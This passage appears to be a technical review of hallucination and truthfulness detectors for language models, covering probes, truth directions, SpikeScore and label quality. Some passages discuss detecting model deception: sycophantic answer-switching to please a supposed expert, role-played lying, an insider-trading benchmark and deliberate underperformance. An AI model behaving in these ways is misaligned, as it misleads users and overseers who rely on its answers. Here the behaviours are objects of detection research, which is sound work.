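The labels on RAGTruth's 17,790 answers mark whether a supplied text supports the answer, not whether the answer is true. In one example, a model describing a restaurant mentions free WiFi, although the data record it was given lists WiFi as unavailable. The claim would still contradict the record if the restaurant had since installed WiFi.

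The answers in RAGTruth come from answering questions, summarising news and describing businesses from JSON data. ReDeEP, then a leading detector of answers that the supplied text doesn't support, compares how strongly a model draws on that text and on what it learned in training. Its AUROC on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B was 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version of ReDeEP.

Dubanowska and colleagues compared it with a rule that flags an answer if it describes a business and ignores everything else. The test set for this model has 150 answers per task. An unsupported claim appears in 123 of the business descriptions, 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries. The rule therefore catches 123 of the 226 unsupported answers (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the other 224 (12%). A yes-or-no rule that catches a share c and wrongly flags a share w has an AUROC of

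½ (1 + c − w) = ½ (1 + 0.544 − 0.121) = 0.712

This is slightly better than SAPLMA's 0.704 and about the same as a semantic entropy probe's 0.714. ReDeEP scores two or three points higher.

Within single tasks, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.395 on business descriptions, 0.636 on questions and 0.577 on summaries. A pooled AUROC can be higher than the AUROC on every single task because it also compares answers from different tasks, as about 73% of the pairs do here. A detector can get most of those pairs right just by scoring business descriptions higher than summaries. Hidden states make this easy, since a linear probe on the last layer detected whether the prompt contained JSON with an AUROC of 1.0.

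Plain linear probes matched or beat more complex detectors in many comparisons. On Llama-2-7B, logistic regression scored 0.795 on the pooled data and 0.638 to 0.690 within tasks. When Dubanowska and colleagues applied the detectors to SQuAD, which also contains questions about passages, logistic regression fell to 0.514, SAPLMA to 0.552 and ReDeEP to 0.516. Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth gave no better results.

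They conclude that detectors of this kind cannot generalize to new data, but their evidence is too narrow to show this. The probes were weak even within single tasks, so they had little signal to transfer, and the meaning of the labels changed along with the data. People marked the errors in RAGTruth, while a language model compared the SQuAD answers with reference answers. Srey and colleagues' probes, trained on errors of memory as well as reading, still worked when the dataset changed within a task. The advice to report RAGTruth scores task by task and to try a trivial rule first still holds.

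### Negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested SAPLMA and contrast-consistent search on LLaMA-30B and found that both methods failed to generalize in very basic ways (also summarised in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*). According to a review of the result by Dubanowska and colleagues, negating the test sentences was enough to reduce SAPLMA to random accuracy.

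A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can learn to detect "true and contains no negation" instead of "true", because both properties match the label on every training sentence. Given 100 negated sentences, half of them true, such a probe labels all 100 false and is right on 50. Adding more affirmative sentences would not reveal the mistake.

Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, can fail here because a feature that only marks negation minimises both of its losses. Normalisation is meant to remove such features, but the probe in these tests still seems to have picked out the negated sentences.

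Adding negated statements to the training data, as Marks and Tegmark did, fixes this confusion, but the approach only works for confusions that someone has already identified. One geometric account holds that true and false statements separate along different directions depending on whether they are affirmative or negated. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that such probing methods are unlikely to find a model's beliefs even if it has any. The experiments alone don't establish that, but they show that a probe can be highly accurate on a tidy set of statements even if it has learned something other than truth.

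### The fields of one citation

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) moved a probe to different parts of the same line of text and kept nearly everything else the same. They asked models to list references on 50 computer science topics from memory. They then checked each reference's author, title, year, venue and DOI (publication identifier) against a bibliographic database, and searched the web in doubtful cases. Two experts agreed with 93% of a sample of the resulting labels.

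For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, researchers trained a separate linear probe for each field of a reference, such as author or year, on the hidden states of that field's tokens. No topic appeared in both the training and test data. The probes had AUROCs of 0.812 to 0.922 on their own field and 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, where 0.5 is chance. For example, a probe that detected invented authors could not reliably detect invented years in the same list of references.

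Chen, Quan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes errors in each field separately. But the year probe may simply have learned which years tend to be wrong, since it worked best at layer 2 of 64, where a hidden state contains little beyond the token itself and its neighbours. The author probe worked best at layer 46, which fits a signal about recall much better.

### Prompts that ask for reasoning

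The prompt can change while the questions stay the same. For example, asking a model to reason before it answers puts new text between the question and the answer, and usually improves the answer.

Cheng and colleagues first tested multiple-choice questions, where the simplest detector is the probability of the chosen option. On ARC, step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 90.5% to 97.7% but lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.860 to 0.774. The AUROC fell in all 18 combinations of two models, three datasets and three reasoning prompts. Once a model has reasoned its way to an option, it gives that option a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound.

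Selection may explain part of the drop, since reasoning cut the errors on ARC from about 111 to 27 and may have removed the easily detected ones first. The AUROC is also uncertain by about 0.05 because it is based on only 27 errors. On the much larger MMLU benchmark, the same model's AUROC fell less, from 0.800 to 0.761, but that estimate is more reliable.

Srey and colleagues tested trained probes, which Cheng and colleagues left out. On ARC and CommonsenseQA, the probes were generally weakest when the prompt asked for one sentence of reasoning. With long reasoning, they recovered part of the loss and sometimes did as well as with direct answers. On a set of hard mathematics problems, reasoning improved both Gemma's accuracy and the probes. Srey and colleagues suspected that the extra text dilutes the signal when a feature averages over all tokens. Averaging over only the answer's tokens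 helped some hidden-state features but made several probability-based features much worse. Dilution is therefore at most part of the explanation.

The recommendation to train probes on direct answers by default can backfire if the goal is to reduce the errors that reach users. In Cheng and colleagues' ARC test, the direct prompt produced 95 errors per 1,000 questions and the reasoning prompt produced 23. A detector would have to catch about three quarters of the errors in the direct answers to match the reasoning prompt without a detector.

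### Training on many datasets

If probes pick up the quirks of one dataset, mixing many datasets should help, because a quirk of one is useless in the rest. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tried this at a large scale. (A hyperplane is the flat boundary that a linear probe draws between true and false.)

On Llama-2-7B-chat, a logistic regression probe trained on TruthfulQA was right 82.3% of the time on other TruthfulQA items but 54.4% of the time on eight other datasets. A difference-of-means probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. On the other datasets, both probes were less accurate than the model's own judgments of the answers, which were right 63.3% of the time. Fine-tuning the whole model on TruthfulQA also gave lower accuracy than those judgments, at 56.5%.

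Liu and colleagues then collected 49 datasets, trained probes on 41 of them and tested on the other eight, which belonged to three tasks absent from training. They picked the one or two attention heads that worked best on each training dataset and joined the heads' outputs into one vector.

| Method, tested on unseen tasks | Accuracy on Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 60.9% |
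| The model's own verdict | 64.8% |
| Logistic regression | 69.2% |
| Difference of means | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 77.7% |

Using a wider variety of datasets helped much more than using more examples from each. Ten examples per dataset, about 400 in all, worked nearly as well as 800 per dataset. On Mistral-7B the difference of means reached 77.1%, nearly 13 points above the best baseline, but on Llama-2-13B it beat the best baseline by only 1.2 points.

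Accuracy was 16 points higher than with training on TruthfulQA alone, but "universal" is a generous word for 70% when guessing gives 50%. Liu and colleagues also took wrong options from multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4-turbo write false answers for most of the datasets that lacked them, so the answers were not the model's own. When they added the test datasets to the training data, logistic regression gained about 3 points on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but went from 64.0% to 90.2% on XSum, a set of news summaries. That large a gain suggests that the false summaries have a recognisable style.

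Training on a mix of datasets worked less well for the long answers tested by Srey and colleagues. They trained their benchmark probes on seven datasets with the models' own answers, but the probe on raw hidden states scored only 0.55 to 0.59.

### SpikeScore

Another remedy keeps the fragile probe but changes how the detector uses its scores. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, note that models often contradict themselves when a user keeps asking. They expected a model to waver more if its first answer was false than if it was true.

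Their detector, SpikeScore, lets the model answer and then continues the conversation with 19 prepared follow-up prompts. A SAPLMA probe scores each of the 20 replies. With Sₖ for the score of reply k, the detector computes

SpikeScore = max over k of | Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁ |

Three consecutive scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.2| = 1.3. A steady climb through 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 gives 0, as does a constant score of 0.9. The result depends only on how sharply the trend in scores changes, so it stays the same if a probe scores everything in a new dataset too high by the same amount.

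Deng and colleagues trained on each of six datasets in turn and tested on the other five. The figures are average AUROCs.

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.527 | 0.528 | 0.521 | 0.527 |
| SAPLMA | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.579 |
| EigenScore | 0.646 | 0.696 | 0.664 | 0.694 |
| ICR Probe | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
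| SpikeScore with perplexity | 0.679 | 0.716 | 0.674 | 0.711 |
| SpikeScore with SAPLMA | 0.747 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.787 |

Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues had found to transfer better than correctness probes, did worse here. ICR Probe, an earlier detector meant to work across datasets, matched SpikeScore on the smallest model and was within a point of it on Qwen3-8B. SpikeScore beat it by about four points on the other two models.

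In the fifth row, perplexity replaces the probe, needs no training and scores between 0.595 and 0.643 by itself. Tracking perplexity through the conversation adds 6 to 9 points, so a good part of SpikeScore's strength comes from the follow-up questions. Training the probe adds roughly another 7 points.

Deng and colleagues also derive a guarantee. In their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, the average SpikeScore of false answers was more than twice that of true ones. Call the average for true answers M. Their standard deviation was at most 0.2M, and that of false answers at most 2.5 times as large, or 0.5M. The difference between a random false answer and a random true one then has a mean above M and a variance of at most 0.04M² + 0.25M² = 0.29M². By a standard inequality (Cantelli's), the difference is positive with a probability of at least

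M² / (M² + 0.29M²) = 0.775

This probability is the AUROC, so the theorem implies an AUROC of at least 0.775. Three of the model's six measured averages are lower, at 0.745, 0.765 and 0.772. The gap may arise because the theorem applies to a pooled mixture of the test datasets, while the measured averages are taken over separate datasets. The theorem's conditions come from the same six datasets as the results, so it doesn't guarantee this AUROC on a new dataset.

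This method takes much more compute than most sampling detectors, which use five or ten short samples. Its performance levels off only after 15 to 20 turns, so checking one answer means generating about 19 more, in a conversation that grows with each turn.

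## One truth direction or several

A probe can fail on a new kind of question for two reasons. The model may represent truth differently for each kind, or it may have a common truth direction that the probe missed because it was trained on only one kind. Varied training data can prepare a probe for unfamiliar questions only if a common direction exists.

### Three views of the geometry

Marks and Tegmark favour a single truth direction. Probes they trained on statements about one topic and their negations also worked on other topics and sentence types. But a single direction doesn't explain why probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones.

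*Truth is Universal*, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, explains the failure with two directions. The general direction t_G points from false to true for all statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones. A statement's hidden state is then roughly

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average over the statement's dataset, τ is 1 for true and −1 for false, and p is 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated.

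Suppose t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 1), and μ has been subtracted from the activations. True and false affirmative statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a probe trained on them learns the direction (1, 1). True and false negated statements lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so that probe gives them all a score of 0. If t_P were longer than t_G, the probe would score false negated statements above true ones. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements learns (1, 0) and classifies all of them correctly.

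In LLaMA-3-8B, two directions accounted for over 60% of the variance related to truth. Adding German translations or sentences joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a significant third direction. Bürger and colleagues built a detector on this model that was 93.9% accurate on new topics, but plain logistic regression trained on the same affirmative and negated statements reached 94.6%. Their detector did clearly better than logistic regression on lies that the model told in role-play, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem (93.8% against 79%). That test had only 104 replies, which one author sorted by hand.

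The relative strength of the two directions depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G explained the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.

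Whether a probe transfers to negated statements also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They used a lenient criterion, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that truth directions are task-specific. They trained probes on models' own answers to seven datasets and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored below 0.5. Probes restricted to a few entries of the hidden state used almost entirely different entries for different tasks. The exceptions were general-knowledge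 datasets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, whose probes were similar and transferred to each other. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports the same pattern in five small models, where every pair among three task directions had a cosine similarity of 0.31 or less.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that all three views are partly right, because a single model contains truth directions that vary in how general they are. They tested this on five kinds of statement.

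| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | A verdict that telling a jury the truth is not wrong |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements of each of the first four kinds, half of them false, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. The false versions were made by inserting "not", changing a number or swapping in a wrong name. The 4,000 ethical items come from an older dataset. The researchers gave the model under test a request for a fact, with the statement filled in as the model's reply.

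For the first extra set, the researchers looked for answers that the model changed to please the user. They asked science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with an introduction from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, the new answer counted as a lie. In the matching honest case, the same expert instead preferred the model's original answer to the same question. Llama-3.3-70B switched 8.5% of the time.

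In the second extra set, ordinary true and false statements follow an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so the true statements count as lies.

On Llama-3.3-70B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds also worked on the other four; the definitional probe, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical statements. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on the two extra sets. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them, including three existing deception benchmarks.

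The two failures matter less for detecting factual errors than the scores suggest. A model that defers to someone with a doctorate in the subject may be weighing evidence rather than lying. A detector of factual errors should flag a false statement whatever role the model is playing, but the labels in the dishonest-person set are reversed, so a perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 there. The probe trained on that set scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, so it had apparently learned something about literal truth with the sign flipped.

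### What the joint probe proves

Ying and colleagues define a truth direction only by how well it separates true statements from false ones. By that definition, the joint probe proves, as they claim, that a domain-general direction exists. But such a direction need not correspond to a single property that the model represents.

Suppose true statements in one domain lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while in another domain they lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on the first domain learns the direction (1, 0), which gives every statement in the second a score of 0. Training on both gives (1, 1), which separates true from false perfectly in each domain. The two domains share no truth direction here, and the joint probe is the sum of two separate detectors. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, a probe can combine many detectors this way.

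Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven of their datasets. It did about as well as a probe made by adding up the weights of seven separate probes, and both fell slightly short of probes trained for each task. When they trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially. Even the best weighted combination of the probes from the other six datasets, fitted with labels from the seventh, did not match a probe trained on the seventh.

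Adding separate directions together cannot explain the transfer among Ying and colleagues' five kinds of statement, because each of those probes was trained on only one kind. Patterns in how Gemini writes false statements could have helped with the four kinds it wrote, but the ethical items came from elsewhere and transferred too. Plain statements therefore seem to share a truth direction. The joint probe's success on the two extra sets is weaker evidence of a shared direction, because no probe trained only on ordinary statements worked on them.

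The joint probe also needs labels from every domain it covers. Ying and colleagues tested it on new examples from the domains it was trained on, and they warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* describes a method that needs fewer labels. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct restricted to a few of the training data's main directions of variation performed almost as well on the target data as a probe trained on that data. When a language model picked the directions by reading examples, the probe closed 78% of the gap on one insider-trading dataset, but only 25% on a test of deliberate underperformance.

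Most of this evidence comes from statements given to the model. The model writes its own answers in the flattery set and the three deception benchmarks, but those labels mark deception. None of Ying and colleagues' sets contains the errors a model makes when it is trying to answer correctly. Azizian and colleagues used such errors, and their probes, like others tested on generated answers, mostly failed to transfer between different kinds of task.

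### Why ordinary cosine similarity misleads

The case for separate truth directions rests partly on low cosine similarities between probes. Ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, but hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupy fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still give almost the same scores.

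Their alternative, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, weights the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / ( √(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb) )

Take the probe directions (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, so they appear to point in rather opposite ways. Now suppose that the first coordinate of the data has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The weighted cosine is

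(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 × (−2)) / (100 + 4) = 96/104 = 0.92

The first coordinate typically varies by 10 and the second by 1, so the first dominates both probes' scores. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

Ying and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each probe and a reference probe trained on the target domain, then tested how well it predicted the first probe's AUROC on that domain. In a linear fit, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

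*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) explains why the fit is so good. Let s be the distance between the average scores of true and false statements, measured in within-group standard deviations. If the scores in each group are normally distributed and half the statements are true, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the reference probe separates the groups very well, the weighted cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²).

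| s | AUROC | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Both quantities level off as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The line 0.5 + 0.56 × cosine predicts AUROCs of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.97 for the last three rows. In tests on three models and 24 datasets, including gender classification and standard language benchmarks, R² was at least 0.93 for the weighted cosine and as low as 0.06 for the ordinary cosine. The relationship was weaker for difference-of-means probes, where R² fell to 0.79, and in simulations with very unbalanced classes.

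The weighted cosine explains transfer but can't replace testing it, because the reference probe needs labelled data from the target domain, and anyone with those labels can compute the AUROC directly. The measure also doesn't change the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues observed. Their ordinary cosines, like those in *Correctness Is a Direction*, are poor evidence that the directions are unrelated, but probes that transfer badly would generally have low weighted cosines as well.

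### Erasing directions

To find truth directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from every hidden state, and trained a new probe on what remained. Each round of this procedure gives a direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next few also worked across domains.

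After removing these directions and others shared by several domains, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of these probes were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the others. The paper is inconsistent about how many shared directions they removed first, giving 14 in one place and 21 in another.

A flaw in the dataset could also produce a direction that predicts labels in only one domain. If Gemini's false statements about fiction had some telltale wording, a probe could learn that wording, which would be useless for statements about logic. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that generated data may contain such clues. Bürger and colleagues had similarly found that true and false statements about cities remained separable after they removed both of their directions. They described what was left as topic-specific features correlated with truth, a more cautious reading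 than "domain-specific truth directions".

A second method, LEACE, removes everything a linear probe could use to predict one domain's labels. After Ying and colleagues used it to erase one kind of truth, probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data. They transferred to some of the remaining domains and failed on others, depending on what had been erased. A model fitted to these patterns gave most weight to directions shared by three to six domains. These selective failures are the best support for a spectrum, because neither one universal direction nor fully separate directions would produce them.

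### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. They paired the right answer to each of 1,024 factual questions with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a direction to Llama-3.1-8B's computation at layer 15 and measured the change in log P(right) − log P(wrong).

Domain-specific directions raised the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The general direction made both answers more probable, but raised the wrong one's probability more. The flattery-specific direction did even more harm. The general direction was trained partly on flattery data, which may be why it did badly on factual questions.

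These effects were small, and smallest where the model initially preferred the wrong answer. Steering mostly strengthened answers that were already right. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for control, possibly because a joint probe adds up specific directions and only the specific directions influence the output. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a correctness direction learned on TruthfulQA affects Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers to other TruthfulQA questions, whereas random directions changed the error rate by only 0.8 percentage points. That direction was specific to one dataset, so the result is compatible with Ying and colleagues' findings.

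### Base models and chat models

A base model only predicts text, and developers train it further to make a chat model. Ying and colleagues found that this further training moves the model's representation of flattery away from those of other kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of statement detected flattery with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. The 0.62 is higher than the 0.55 reported earlier for the same chat model, probably because these probes used a much stronger penalty on large weights. In two Qwen models, the shift appeared only with the stronger penalty.

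Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do. Their evidence is only a correlation, and *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) complicates the explanation. In twelve open models, many of the attention heads that responded most to false statements were also among those that responded most when a user stated a false belief, with a median overlap of 67%. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreeing with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%).

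Two tasks can use the same heads but different directions, because one head can write a different vector for each. When Pandey tested matters of opinion, many of the same heads were active but wrote in a direction nearly perpendicular to the factual one. For factual claims, a probe transferred between the two tasks in Gemma with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.55 for Ying and colleagues. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Pandey compared users who were wrong with users who were right, which is close to a test of factual truth, while Ying and colleagues compared answers the model had changed with answers it had kept.

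## Re-scoring the detectors with better correctness labels

Pandey and Ying and colleagues got different results largely because they counted different things as false. An AUROC can also change when only the labelling method changes, not the definition of "false", and *The Illusion of Progress* measured by how much. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, then ran six detectors that need no training on the answers. They computed each AUROC twice from the same answers and error scores, once with ROUGE-L labels and once with labels from GPT-4o mini.

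### A correct answer that ROUGE marks wrong

One question asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The model answered, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", and the reference answer was "1813". The two share one word, which is one of the answer's 12 words and the whole of the reference, so the ROUGE-L score is

F1 = 2 × (1/12 × 1) / (1/12 + 1) = 2/13 = 0.15

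That is below the cut-off of 0.3, so the answer is labelled an error. If a reference of m words appears in full inside an answer of n words, the score is 2m/(n + m). An answer containing a one-word reference is therefore labelled correct only if it has at most five words, and one containing a two-word reference only if it has at most eleven.

Mistral tended to answer in sentences, so the ROUGE rule marked far fewer of its answers as correct than GPT-4o mini did. The figures were 7.8% and 39.0% on NQ-Open, and 29.0% and 64.8% on TriviaQA.

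### The check against human labels

To find out which labels to trust, the researchers had three people judge 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, focusing on cases where ROUGE and GPT-4o mini disagreed. The annotators were volunteers the researchers knew, and they agreed well with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The published scores imply that the annotators judged 70 of the 200 answers wrong. They also imply the counts in the first two columns below.

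| Label source | Answers marked wrong | Of these, wrong according to people | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 167 | 67 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91 | 67 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |

Both methods caught nearly all the real errors, but ROUGE also marked 100 correct answers as wrong. One passage of the paper describes ROUGE's precision as high, but it is only 0.401.

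An appendix describes the sample as answers on which the two labels disagreed, but they must have agreed on some. Otherwise, exactly one label would have identified each real error, and the two recalls would add up to 1. The sample was also not random. GPT-4o mini marked 46% of these answers wrong, compared with more than 60% of all Mistral's NQ-Open answers. ROUGE would probably do better on a random sample, and the judge might too. In this sample, the judge was wrong about 24 of the 91 answers it marked as errors.

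### The re-scored AUROCs

The table gives mean AUROCs over the three datasets, for prompts without example answers. The researchers added effective rank, which estimates how many directions an answer's hidden states spread over. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their total. The last two rows are baselines that measure only the length of the text.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
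|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Hidden Score (from *LLM-Check*) | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
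| Mean length of ten samples | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |

Under ROUGE-based labels, EigenScore beats semantic entropy on both models, much as it beat its rivals in most of Chen and colleagues' original tests. Under the judge's labels the ranking reverses, and EigenScore trails semantic entropy by 7 points on Llama and 6 on Mistral.

The paper's headline figure is a drop of up to 45.9%, for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the 0.268 difference divided by the lower score. Dividing by the original score, as is normal, gives 31%. Another of the paper's tables does divide by the original score, so effective rank's fall on Llama appears as 20.2% in one place and 16.7% in another. Neither calculation is very informative, because guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. Perplexity's margin over guessing shrank by about three quarters,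 from 0.352 to 0.084.

It is also unclear what the 0.852 measured. On Mistral, perplexity tended to fall as answers got longer (a correlation of −0.42), while ROUGE mostly marked long answers as errors. Using high perplexity to predict errors should therefore have given an AUROC below 0.5. Yet no AUROC in the study is below 0.5, which suggests that the researchers reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way round. If so, the headline drop is for a detector that flags *low* perplexity, although perplexity detectors are meant to flag high perplexity.

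### Why random labelling mistakes can't explain the drop

Bad labels do not normally flatter a detector. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for labels that flip at random with probability p:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

The formula is exact when half of the answers are false. If one label in ten is flipped at random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74, and one with 0.70 scores 0.66. Both scores move towards 0.5 but keep their order. So if ROUGE's errors had been random, replacing it with a better judge would have raised the scores.

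Most of the scores fell, which suggests that the labelling mistakes correlate with something the detectors also respond to. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) analyses this case. If a labelling method tends to mark as wrong the same answers that a detector flags, whether or not they are wrong, the detector's AUROC is too high. The size of the error differs between detectors, so their ranking can change too. The paper's main example of such a shared influence is answer length.

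### Answer length as a detector

Under ROUGE, the number of tokens in the answer beat all six detectors on both models, with mean AUROCs of 0.790 and 0.908. The formula 2m/(n + m) explains why. References in these datasets are mostly one or two words long, so the rule will usually mark an answer of about a dozen words or more wrong whatever its content, and answer length largely predicts the labels.

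EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. This fits how it works, because word-for-word repeats lower the score and models repeat short answers word for word more often than long ones. Semantic entropy, whose results changed less, had lower correlations of 0.44 and 0.63.

The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 with one extra copy and to 0.964 with four. Under the ROUGE rule, a correct five-word answer to a question with a one-word reference scores 0.33, but the same answer given twice scores 0.18 and is labeled an error.

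Length still had some predictive value under the judge's labels, scoring 0.643 on Llama and 0.644 on Mistral. The mean length of the ten samples came within about a point of EigenScore on both models. Wrong answers really were longer on average, and the researchers suggest this is because a model that has made a mistake goes on to elaborate on it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports a much steeper pattern on a dataset with very varied answer lengths, where the share of answers containing errors rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

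Results from other studies differ on how strong the length baseline is. When Santilli and colleagues switched to language-model judges, their length baselines dropped to last place among the detectors. Their prompt had asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which probably reduced the variation in answer length. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 methods using the average of several judges. Answer length finished in the top three in 31% of their settings and EigenScore in 13%. When they instead scored each method with the labelling rule that favoured it most, the figures rose to 56% and 25%.

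A detector's designers can check for this problem in at least two ways. One is to compute the AUROC separately for answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for a detector built on a model's internal signals, which scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in each of four length bands. The other is to measure the correlation between the score and length after controlling for correctness. *The First Token Knows* (2026) does this for a confidence score based on the first token of the answer. On PopQA, the correlation for a Llama model shrank from −0.16 to −0.02, so almost all of it was due to wrong answers being longer. On TriviaQA it only shrank from −0.23 to −0.18, and the paper lists the remainder as a limitation.

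### Prompts with example answers

If long answers cause the trouble, shorter ones should help. To encourage them, the prompt in a second round contained five sample questions with answers such as "Paris" and "Cheetah". ROUGE then accepted 20.9% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, up from 7.8% but still well below the judge's 35.8%.

The gap between the two sets of labels narrowed for most detectors. EigenScore's mean AUROC was 0.761 under ROUGE and 0.746 under the judge on Llama, and 0.760 and 0.694 on Mistral. Semantic entropy scored 0.742 and 0.773 on Llama, and 0.750 and 0.732 on Mistral. For length-normalised entropy on Mistral, the gap grew from 5 points to 10. Token counts remained competitive under the judge's labels. On Mistral, answer length scored 0.693, about the same as EigenScore. On Llama it scored only 0.671, but the spread of the ten samples' lengths scored 0.751, half a point above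 EigenScore.

### Mistakes by the judge

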